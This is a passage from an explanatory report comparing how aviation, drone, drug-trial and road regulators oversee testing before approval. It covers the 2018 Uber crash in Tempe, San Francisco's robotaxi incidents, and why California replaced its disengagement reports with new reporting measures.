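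The same rules limited flights to daylight and good visibility unless the FAA authorised otherwise. The pilot had to tell air traffic control and everyone on board that the aircraft was experimental. The rules also generally prohibited carrying passengers or cargo commercially.

Distance is the main protection for people on the ground. A separate rule, eCFR's *§ 91.305 Flight test areas*, allows flight tests only "over open water, or sparsely populated areas, having light air traffic". If a wing fails over the sea, the crew may die, but probably nobody else will. Road regulators can only partly use this approach. An aircraft handles much the same over a desert as over a city, but a robotaxi company that starts in quiet suburbs eventually has to learn how its car behaves among crowds.

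The FAA has recently loosened two of these limits. Experimental aircraft have long needed its permission to fly over densely populated areas, and under the older wording it could grant this only for takeoff and landing. FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet* explains that, from 24 July 2026, the agency can allow certain experimental aircraft to fly there in all phases of flight. This change probably matters most for aircraft that have finished their initial tests, because the draft instructions still keep unproven aircraft over water or sparsely populated land, with a narrow exception for some manufacturers' takeoffs and landings.

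The other change affects people who build aircraft at home. The FAA used to assign each of them a test area automatically. Builders may now test anywhere in the United States that meets the existing rule on sparsely populated areas, according to *FAA Issues Order 8130.2M* (2026) by EAA, an association of aviation enthusiasts. The FAA can still assign an area if safety requires it. Otherwise the operator decides whether a particular airport is suitable. EAA warned its members that the flexible wording will last only if they use it responsibly.

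### Drones beyond the operator's sight

The pilot of an ordinary experimental aircraft shares the danger and can look out for other traffic. A drone has nobody on board, so the FAA needed other ways to prevent collisions. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2017) started from five precautions for experimental drones: a certificated pilot, visual observers, keeping the drone within sight, flying in daytime and good weather, and not flying over densely populated areas.

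Inspectors then scored each programme for risk and put it in one of three groups. Low-scoring programmes had fewer certification tasks to complete. Inspectors had to rescore a programme when it changed. If a company wanted to fly higher, add external fuel tanks or move closer to an airport with a control tower, its programme might move into a higher group, and the company would have to meet that group's requirements before the FAA would authorise the change. Unlike California's fixed list of changes, a risk score can reflect the combined risk of small changes that would each look harmless alone.

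The FAA certified the drone together with its control station, data link and any launch equipment. This makes sense because a sound aircraft with an unreliable radio link is still dangerous.

Keeping the drone in sight is a good precaution for a test over a field, but it rules out much of what companies want to test, such as delivering parcels across a city or inspecting fifty miles of power line. Under Part 107, the rules for small commercial drones, most operators need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Waivers let the FAA review each case, but they are hard to manage for thousands of routine flights.

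The FAA's proposed replacement is Part 108, a general framework for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, a law firm's summary, quotes the agency as including flight testing among the intended uses, alongside package delivery, farming and surveying. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025, and Congress had given it 16 months from then, until 7 December 2026, to finish the rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the final version was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July.

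Part of the argument is about right of way. Under the proposal, pilots whose aircraft do not broadcast their position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. A farmer flying an old aircraft with no transmitter, for example, could have to spot and avoid a small drone whose operator may be miles away. The proposal makes exceptions around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Even so, it would shift some of the duty to avoid collisions from drone operators to pilots who were already flying. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened public comments on this in January 2026, and that Congress's auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

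The FAA has used trial programmes to learn what the permanent rules should be. It ran a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020, which the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes as part of a phased approach to letting drones into shared airspace. A later programme, BEYOND, ended in 2025. Its second phase will study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026).

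### Drug trials

Medicine has the most developed system for controlling tests before approval, partly because of a disaster during testing. The US never approved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. But around 1960 its American distributor supplied the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigational use", and they gave it to about 20,000 patients. The law at the time put few conditions on such trials. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued new rules for testing the following year.

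A company or researcher who wants to give an unapproved drug to people must generally send the FDA an investigational new drug application. The application must include results from animal and laboratory studies, details of how the drug is made, any earlier experience with it in humans, and a protocol for the trial. The protocol states who can take part, what doses they will get, and how the researchers will monitor them.

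The sponsor, meaning whoever takes responsibility for the trial, must then wait 30 days. If the FDA does not object in that time, the trial may go ahead. This is a cross between notification and approval. The regulator has time to read the evidence but, unlike California's DMV, can't delay a trial indefinitely by failing to answer. But an overworked regulator might let a poor application through by default. The EU's AI Act has a similar default for some real-world tests of AI systems.

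In addition to the FDA's review, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve the trial before it starts. The board needs at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It then reviews the trial periodically and can suspend it.

Drug trials grow in stages. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly tests safety and dosage. Phase 2 may involve up to several hundred people, and Phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. If 20 people take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the reaction could still affect up to about 14% of patients. If none of 3,000 people has it, that upper bound falls to about 0.1%. A small early trial can therefore reveal only common harms, but it does so while few people are exposed.

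The pace within a stage can matter as much as its size. In March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy volunteers doses of TGN1412, an antibody nobody had taken before, about ten minutes apart. All six became critically ill within hours but survived. The British regulator had approved the trial. If the researchers had dosed one person and waited a day, they would probably have harmed only that person. European guidance now recommends such a gap. None of the road regimes has a close equivalent, although a regulator could require a company to run new software on one car before updating the whole fleet.

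While a drug trial runs, doctors look after the participants and the sponsor must monitor the trial as a whole. Large trials often also have an independent data monitoring committee, whose members should have no financial stake in the result. In many trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, so a doctor who sees two heart attacks can't tell whether the drug is responsible. The committee can see which group each patient is in and can recommend stopping the trial early. A robotaxi company has no such committee and normally judges its own test data.

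The sponsor of a drug trial must tell the FDA within 15 days about a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and within seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. It must also warn the other doctors who are giving people the drug, so they can protect their patients while the FDA is still reading the report.

The FDA can impose a clinical hold, which delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one that is under way. One ground is an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. Another is that the application doesn't contain enough information to judge the risk. Because of this second ground, the FDA can stop a trial without proving that the drug is dangerous. The sponsor has to supply the missing evidence before the trial can proceed.

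A hold can be partial, much like California's new restrictions. The FDA might block a higher dose while letting the lower dose continue. During a full hold, researchers may not recruit new participants, and they must generally take existing ones off the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. The sponsor can restart only with the FDA's permission, and the agency has 30 days to reply to the sponsor's complete response to the hold. A sponsor that finds an unreasonable and significant risk must end the trial within five working days, even without an FDA order.

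### Approval, notice and codes of practice compared

| Regime | Before the first test | Main limits | Who watches | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona (driverless cars) | Company files a statement | Traffic law | Company | State government |
| Britain (trialling code) | No application | Road and insurance law, plus voluntary guidance | Driver or operator, possibly remote | Police and courts |
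| Germany | Federal authority approves | Conditions on the approval | Driver or on-site supervisor | Federal authority |
| China | Local authorities confirm a declaration | Named roads and period | Test driver | Local authorities and police |
| US experimental aircraft | FAA inspects and certifies | Purpose, area, daylight, population below | Pilot | FAA |
| US drug trials | FDA has 30 days to object; ethics board approves | Protocol, dose, number of participants | Doctors, sponsor, often an independent committee | FDA, ethics board or sponsor |

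All of these regimes accept that a test has to begin before anyone knows the product is safe. Most keep someone nearby who can intervene, and most start with a small or sheltered version of the test. They differ far more in how much the regulator learns before the test begins.

A notification regime is attractive for a young industry because it costs little and the state at least learns who is testing. Arizona got years of driverless testing this way, and companies that would have waited months elsewhere could start at once. But a notice protects people only if someone reads it and has the power to act on it. Drug trials have a 30-day wait during which the regulator can object, and that fairly small change can turn a notice into a real review.

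Codes of practice work best where the companies are few, well known and worried about their reputations. They can also cover things that are hard to put into law, such as how a safety driver should stay alert. As more companies start testing, one of them is more likely to ignore the code, and the regulator may not find out which until after an accident.

Of the three, only prior approval can keep a clearly unready product out of a public test. It is also the most expensive, and it requires a regulator whose staff understand the evidence. The FDA employs doctors, toxicologists and statisticians for this work. A regulator without such staff might approve nearly everything, or delay good tests because it can't tell them from bad ones.

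### People who have not agreed to the test

Participants in a drug trial normally give informed consent. Researchers must explain the purpose, the risks and the alternatives, and participants can leave at any time. Pedestrians in front of a test car and families living under a test aircraft's flight path have not given such consent, and may not know that a test is happening.

Review is often stricter for tests on people who have consented than for tests that expose people who have not. A drug trial needs review by an ethics board and a regulator even though every participant has signed a consent form, while a company can test a car in Arizona among people who have not consented. This is partly because the risk to each person differs. Someone taking an untried drug might face a substantial chance of harm, while a pedestrian who passes a test car once faces a tiny one. People also accept risks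 from human drivers every day without being asked. But a fleet passes many pedestrians, and small risks to each of them can add up to a death.

Medical researchers can't always get consent either. A patient in cardiac arrest can't agree to join a trial, yet doctors can improve treatment for cardiac arrest only by studying such patients. The FDA allows these trials to proceed without consent under strict conditions. The patient's life must be in danger, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit. Before the trial, the researchers must consult the community where it will take place and publicise their plans. They must also set up an independent data monitoring committee, which is optional in most trials.

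A road test could meet some of these conditions. A company could hold public meetings in the neighbourhoods where it will drive and appoint outsiders to review its crash data. But the test could not meet the condition about direct benefit, because a pedestrian gains nothing from being near a test car, even if safer cars help everyone later.

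## What tests on public roads have done to bystanders

The best-documented harm to someone who had not agreed to take part in a road test is the death of Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk, when a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit her at 39 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

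### The Tempe crash

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had working street lights. The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. At 44 mph, the car could have stopped in about 70 feet by braking hard.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
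|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
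| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Too late to steer around it; began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object as she walked across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though the company's test drivers routinely met jaywalkers and were trained for this with motorised dummies on a closed course.

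Uber had also limited what the car could do in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the test driver took over. Uber added this delay because the system sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. Other drivers had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in eighteen months. If the permitted braking could not prevent a crash after that second, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. In Tempe, the alarm sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

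A calculation suggests that the delay mattered. When the delay began, the car was going 43 mph and was about 73 feet from Herzberg. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at far less than 39 mph.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory systems on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may overstate how well the systems would have worked. But when Thatcham Research, a British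 organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber fixed the radar and braking conflicts after the crash and kept Volvo's systems on when it resumed testing nine months later.

These decisions left the test driver as the main protection, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. One lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where it later happened. On the final lap, she looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

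Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. It banned test drivers from using phones and filmed them, but supervisors rarely watched the footage unless someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had completed the route 73 times and received an award for her performance.

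In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person used to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave that job to the test driver after a tablet made it simpler, which let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

The NTSB concluded that the test driver's inattention was the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement. Visual Expert, a commentator's website, argues instead that both Uber and Herzberg had a far better opportunity than the test driver to prevent the collision. This seems right about Uber, which had months to consider a car with no emergency braking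 and one person watching it. A regulator can also do more about the company's mistakes, since a permit can forbid one-person crews but can't make a driver pay attention.

Arizona had no such permit, and Uber didn't have to file anything because it kept a person in the driver's seat. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and that experts review each application. It urged the association of state motor vehicle administrators to promote the same approach elsewhere. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to make companies' voluntary safety self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. It told Uber to finish setting up a formal system for finding and controlling risks.

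Neither Arizona nor the federal regulator has followed this advice, but Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the testing guidance they published in July 2018. Under that guidance, a company testing above 25 mph had to put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone test driver extra training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and all used two people.

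### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The test driver's job itself makes inattention likely, although a more conscientious driver would have put her phone away. The NTSB cites research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring showing that people become complacent when they supervise automation. They are worse at spotting failures when failures are rare, so they tend to become less watchful as the system improves.

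A test driver's declining attention can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose an early version makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 5% of them, so one mistake goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. A later version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has grown used to doing nothing and misses half of them. One mistake still goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles, so pedestrians are no safer even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes.

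In experiments, people monitoring automated cars lose attention quite quickly. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people watched for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and they found the work demanding and stressful. Rice University (2019) describes a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers, who had to spot cars that had stopped dangerously at junctions or were intruding into their lane. Their accuracy was at best about 88% in the first ten minutes, and it fell by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes.

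These were ordinary drivers in a simulator, where a mistake hurts nobody, so trained test drivers might do better. But a real test driver may work for hours and see far fewer hazards, and tiredness probably makes this worse. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared supervising with driving manually and found that supervising brings out sleepiness that manual driving hides.

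After noticing a hazard, the test driver still has to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how long this takes, measured from the car's takeover alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. At 45 mph, a car travels 75 feet in 1.14 seconds and 180 feet in 2.72 seconds.

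Even the shorter time may be optimistic for a test. Liang and colleagues point out that a significant minority of people take much longer than the average. The time is also measured from when the car asks for help, but software that has misread the road may give no warning, so a test driver often has to notice the fault unprompted. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising automation first braked or steered significantly later, and closer to a collision, than when they were driving themselves.

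Training doesn't ensure that drivers pay attention. The Tempe driver had completed a three-week course, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge as a factor. Training is still useful for teaching drivers how the system fails and how to recover the car, which are hard to work out in an emergency.

Cameras help more if someone acts on what they show. Uber's new cameras sounded a chime when the test driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. This would probably have ended the television habit on the first day. But a person can watch the road and still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 people. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers'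 eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. All 21 had trusted the system highly and most likely expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

The case for a second person rests more on reasoning than on experiments. If two people each independently miss 20% of dangerous mistakes, only 4% get past both. Real crews will do worse, because both people may be bored at the same time or each may rely on the other. Still, having a colleague in the next seat would deter most people from watching television for 39 minutes at work. The second person can also handle the tablet, so the test driver never has to look away from the road to record something.

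Shorter shifts may also help. Uber used to allow ten hours of driving a day. After the crash, it allowed four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. Since attention in the simulators declined within 40 minutes, even two hours without a break seems long. Leaving the factory emergency brakes on may be the best precaution, because fatigue doesn't affect them.

### Blocked streets and fire engines in San Francisco

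A test can also harm people who are nowhere near the car. In San Francisco in 2022 and 2023, driverless cars stopped unexpectedly in traffic, blocked public transport, drove over fire hoses and entered emergency scenes. A car that stops in front of a fire engine can delay help for someone several streets away.

Delays of this kind matter in San Francisco because its fire service is so busy. According to the City & County of San Francisco's August 2023 presentation, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, one of the city's fire engines answered about 9,100 calls a year, or about one an hour, more than any other engine in the country. By then, the city had received reports of almost 600 incidents since driverless operations began, and it thought this was probably a fraction of the true number. The fire department had written about 50 reports of interference so far that year.

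In spring 2023, the San Francisco news site Mission Local had obtained only about 15 fire department reports on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, most of them from April. By early August there were 55 (Mission Local, 2023). Firefighters had been using a form called "Unusual Occurrence", which the department renamed "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" in June.

The rise doesn't prove that the cars were getting worse, because Waymo and Cruise were running more of them and firefighters may have become more willing to fill in the form. Calculating a rate would have required the companies' own records, but neither disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly or got in the way of emergency crews. One emergency worker said the companies had "made every effort to work with us", but added that "they do not have a good product".

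The companies were also hard to reach in an emergency. Julia Friedlander, the city's transport official for automated driving, complained that firefighters and police officers often waited several minutes for a company to answer the phone (Mission Local, 2023). She wanted the number of incidents to fall before the companies expanded. The California Public Utilities Commission nevertheless voted that month to let both companies charge for rides across the city at any hour.

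On 17 August, a Cruise car failed to give way to a fire department vehicle heading to an emergency with its lights and sirens on, and the two collided. The San Francisco Standard (2023) reported that a passenger was injured and that the DMV asked Cruise the next day to halve its fleet in the city. San Francisco cited the crash in asking the CPUC to reconsider its decision and pause the expansion. The city could give a driverless car a parking ticket but had no authority over how the companies ran their fleets.

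Cruise already had a limited paid service by then, so not all of these cars were legally being tested, but a car across a fire hose obstructs the crew whether or not it is on a test.

The DMV's 2026 limits give companies 30 seconds to answer an emergency line and two minutes to direct a fleet away from an area. They address the complaints about communication fairly directly. Thirty seconds is a large improvement on several minutes, but two minutes is less impressive, because a car travelling at 25 mph covers more than three-quarters of a mile in that time and could reach the fire before the message reaches the car. Neither limit covers how quickly a company must move a car already in the way.

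### Whether later benefits can justify the risk

People who defend road testing usually acknowledge that it exposes bystanders to a risk they didn't agree to. They argue that road tests give engineers knowledge they can't get from simulation, and that this knowledge may save enough lives later to justify the danger now. People can reasonably object to each part of this argument.

The objection that bystanders didn't consent to the tests may be too broad, since pedestrians don't individually agree to share the road with learner drivers either. The public accepts learners through its laws, and it could accept test cars in the same way. But Arizona allowed the tests through a governor's order rather than a vote of the legislature, which is weaker evidence of public acceptance. The comparison also works only if the risks are similar. Someone crossing the road in Tempe could reasonably have assumed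 that a new Volvo's automatic emergency braking was working, but it was turned off during the test.

Perhaps the best response is to require that a test car with its human supervisor be no more dangerous to bystanders than the ordinary car it replaces. Bystanders' consent would then matter much less. No affordable amount of test driving could prove that a car meets this standard for deaths, but a regulator can at least forbid changes that plainly make the car more dangerous, such as switching off its emergency brakes without an equally good replacement.

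The NTSB told the federal transport department in 2018 that on-road testing "cannot serve to demonstrate safety", and argued that companies should define what makes their systems safe before they start testing. The Tempe crash shows that a company can use public roads to discover what it could have learned elsewhere. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber already knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, so it could probably have exposed the fault with a dummy and a bicycle on a closed course. Real streets do produce surprises that simulators miss, because simulators contain only what engineers have thought to put in them. But the need for knowledge justifies testing on public roads only when engineers can't answer the question somewhere safer.

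The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on US roads in 2018 and that most of these deaths were directly linked to human error. If self-driving cars eventually prevented a tenth of US road deaths, introducing them one month earlier would save about 300 people. A few deaths during testing might look acceptable compared with that possible benefit.

But tests endanger real people, while the 300 lives are hypothetical. Automated cars that remove human error can also make errors of their own, as in Tempe. Careless testing may even delay the benefit. Uber stopped its road tests in every city after the crash, and when it resumed in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

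Some people would reject the calculation altogether because they think it is wrong to endanger one person without her consent, however many others benefit. This is hard to accept in full, because a speeding ambulance also endangers people without their consent for someone else's benefit. A weaker claim, that a company that expects to profit from a test should pay to protect the people around it, is more convincing.

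Even someone who accepts the calculation has to compare Uber's testing with safer testing, not just with no testing. A second person in each car and a working emergency brake would have required some extra wages and engineering time, and would have slowed Uber's programme a little. The prospect of saving lives later gave Uber a reason to test on public roads, but very little reason to omit either of these precautions.

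## Reporting disengagements and crashes

A regulator that licenses tests of self-driving cars can't tell whether the cars are getting better or worse unless it makes companies report what happens, as San Francisco found in 2023. From 2014 to 2026, California required companies with testing permits to report disengagements, the occasions when autonomous mode switched off during a test. A separate federal system collects crash reports, but it depends on companies describing their own crashes honestly, which Cruise failed to do in October 2023.

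### What the annual reports counted

Under the DMV's old definition, quoted in *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019), a disengagement occurred when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Each company sent the DMV an annual report of its total autonomous miles on public roads and its disengagements, with the location and circumstances of each. The DMV published the reports and enforced the duty to file them. When Pegasus Technology Holdings sent no report for 2023, the DMV said it was suspending the company's permit, according to The Robot Report.

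The final reports cover the year to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives totals of 4,498,066 miles for the year before, including 552,895 without a safety driver, and more than 9 million for the year before that. These swings are hard to interpret because the reports left out simulation, private roads, other states and anything driven under a deployment permit. A company that turned a test service into a commercial one would therefore seem to have cut its driving.

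Journalists and campaigners usually divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked the companies. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, put Waymo first with about 29,900 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with about 28,500. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog did the same with three companies' final figures in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

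| Company | Test miles, year to November 2025 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro's figure had fallen from 2,044 the year before, and Consumer Watchdog took this as evidence that the robotaxi Nuro was developing with Uber was not ready. The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. But Claims Journal (2020) pointed out that in 2020 they were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. People were therefore likely to use them to compare companies anyway.

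### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary robotaxi startup in Sacramento, has a competitor called Bristlecone that runs identical software. The software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles on average on downtown streets, and every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads. Each company drives 100,000 test miles in a year. Tamarack drives 80,000 of them downtown and Bristlecone only 10,000, so Tamarack's cars make about 82 dangerous mistakes and Bristlecone's about 19. Even if both companies reported perfectly, Bristlecone would look more than four times as safe.

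Different instructions to test drivers widen the gap. Tamarack tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. They correct all 82 mistakes and take over another 738 times when the car would have coped. Bristlecone tells its drivers to wait until they are sure the car is wrong. They correct ten mistakes and react too late to the other nine, which by luck end without a crash.

The companies also count takeovers differently. Tamarack reports every one. Bristlecone replays each of its own in simulation and reports only the two that its simulator predicts would have ended in a collision.

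| | Tamarack | Bristlecone |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Miles driven downtown | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous mistakes by the software | 82 | 19 |
| Mistakes the test drivers corrected | 82 | 10 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 738 | 0 |
| Disengagements reported | 820 | 2 |
| Miles per disengagement | 122 | 50,000 |

Bristlecone's ratio is about 410 times better than Tamarack's, although both companies use the same software and Bristlecone's drivers left nine dangerous mistakes uncorrected. Tamarack could close much of the gap immediately by telling its drivers to intervene less. A test driver who watched television through an uneventful shift might record no disengagements. Ranking companies by this ratio therefore rewards them for not intervening, which regulators should especially want to avoid after the Tempe crash.

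Real companies' reports had the same problems. The Robot Report says each company had to decide for itself what counted as a disengagement, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) calls the figure "a messy statistic" because teams reported different things. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, used simulation in the early years to help decide which takeovers had mattered for safety. Apple's 2018 report implied a disengagement about every 1.1 miles. Partway through the year, however, Apple switched to counting only "important" disengagements, and from then on it had 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Most of that improvement presumably came from the new definition, though better software may explain some of it.

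Waymo's record suggests that the choice of roads matters too. Its ratio fell by about a third between the 2020 and 2025 reports. Over that period the company went from supervised tests to a commercial driverless service, so it seems unlikely that its software became a third worse. More plausibly, its easier driving had moved to a deployment permit, which the reports don't cover, and its test drivers were spending more time on new areas and new vehicles. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether Nuro's fall has a similar explanation or its software really was worse.

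Chance also adds uncertainty when the numbers are small. If Zoox's true rate stayed constant, 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles would be compatible with a rate from about one every 39,000 miles to one every 99,000.

Researchers used the reports anyway, since they had little other data. In a 2018 paper, Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Illinois analysed 5,328 disengagements by twelve companies over about 1.1 million miles. They attributed 64% to the machine-learning parts of the system, which had made an error or reached a decision too late. This is a better use of the data because it relies on the companies' descriptions of what went wrong and doesn't need them to count disengagements in the same way.

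A 2016 study by Dixit, Chand and Nair found that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control. Drivers who had experienced more automatic disengagements were more likely to take over on their own initiative, and drivers reacted more slowly as the miles accumulated. The researchers suggested that changes in drivers' trust in the car caused both effects. If so, a company's disengagement count partly measures its drivers' trust, and it could fall simply because they became complacent.

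### What California counts instead

California's DMV has since accepted most of these criticisms. It removed disengagement reporting, which it said "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had opposed expanding the reports, arguing that drivers often switch off autonomous mode for routine reasons and that other measures are more directly related to safety. Although companies had an obvious interest in ending embarrassing public comparisons, these arguments were mostly right.

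The DMV's explanation also shows how unclear the old measure was. The DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the definition Crowe quoted covered only failures and cases where safety required a takeover. If the regulator could describe the rule in two such different ways, companies could hardly be expected to produce comparable counts.

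Four kinds of monthly report replace the annual report. The California DMV requires a report even when there is nothing to declare, so a missing report can't be mistaken for a clean record.

| Measure | Which tests | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | With a test driver | Each takeover in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, with its time, place and cause |
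| Immobilisations | Driverless | Each time a car gets stuck, how long it stood there and how someone moved it |
| Hard braking | Both | Each loss of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) from braking harder than 5 m/s² (about half of g) for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more |
| Mileage | Both | Autonomous miles for each car, separated by type of permit |

The DMV adopted the rules in April 2026, but each of these duties starts 120 days after the rules take effect. California regulations filed in the spring take effect on 1 July by default, so the new reports would start on 29 October. The last disengagement reports ended with November 2025, so most of a year's testing probably appears in neither the old reports nor the new ones.

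The immobilisation reports directly address San Francisco's complaints. A company must state whether the stuck car was blocking an emergency vehicle or a fire station, interfering with an emergency scene or standing on rail tracks. It must also report whether several of its cars got stuck within 50 metres of each other, as could happen if they all lost their data connection. Companies also report monthly mileage, so the DMV can calculate how often cars get stuck per mile, which nobody outside the companies could do in 2023.

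The DMV also plans to collect data on system failures, immobilisations and mileage from commercial services, according to its February 2026 announcement. A company's record should then be less likely to change merely because some of its cars have moved to a different permit.

System failures are a narrower category than disengagements, and a company still has to judge what belongs in it. Suppose the test driver in Tempe had looked up in time and braked. Under the old definition, Uber would have had to report this, because safe operation required her to take over. Under the new one, Uber would have to decide whether the software had malfunctioned. An engineer might honestly say it had not, because it behaved as Uber had designed it, even though the design was bad. The DMV might well disagree, since the definition includes "degraded" performance, but it would first have to learn of the takeover.

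One improvement is that a company must now report a system failure regardless of what its simulator predicts would have happened next, so Bristlecone could not use simulation to justify reporting only two of its ten takeovers.

Hard braking is closer to a measure of near misses, and the reports include what the car's software detected when it braked. Some entries may be "no recognized object". A company with many of these has cars that brake for things that aren't there, the fault that led Uber to restrict emergency braking. But the measure also creates a bad incentive, because a company can lower its count by making its cars brake less readily. The car that killed Elaine Herzberg barely braked before it hit her, so low braking figures are reassuring only if the crash figures are low too.

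The California DMV narrowed the braking rule after companies commented on it. It wanted to avoid collecting reports of harmless or even sensible manoeuvres that might mislead the public about safety, and it argued that unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads. That is true for the driver behind, but the 35 mph cut-off excludes many of the city streets where pedestrians are most likely to step in front of a car.

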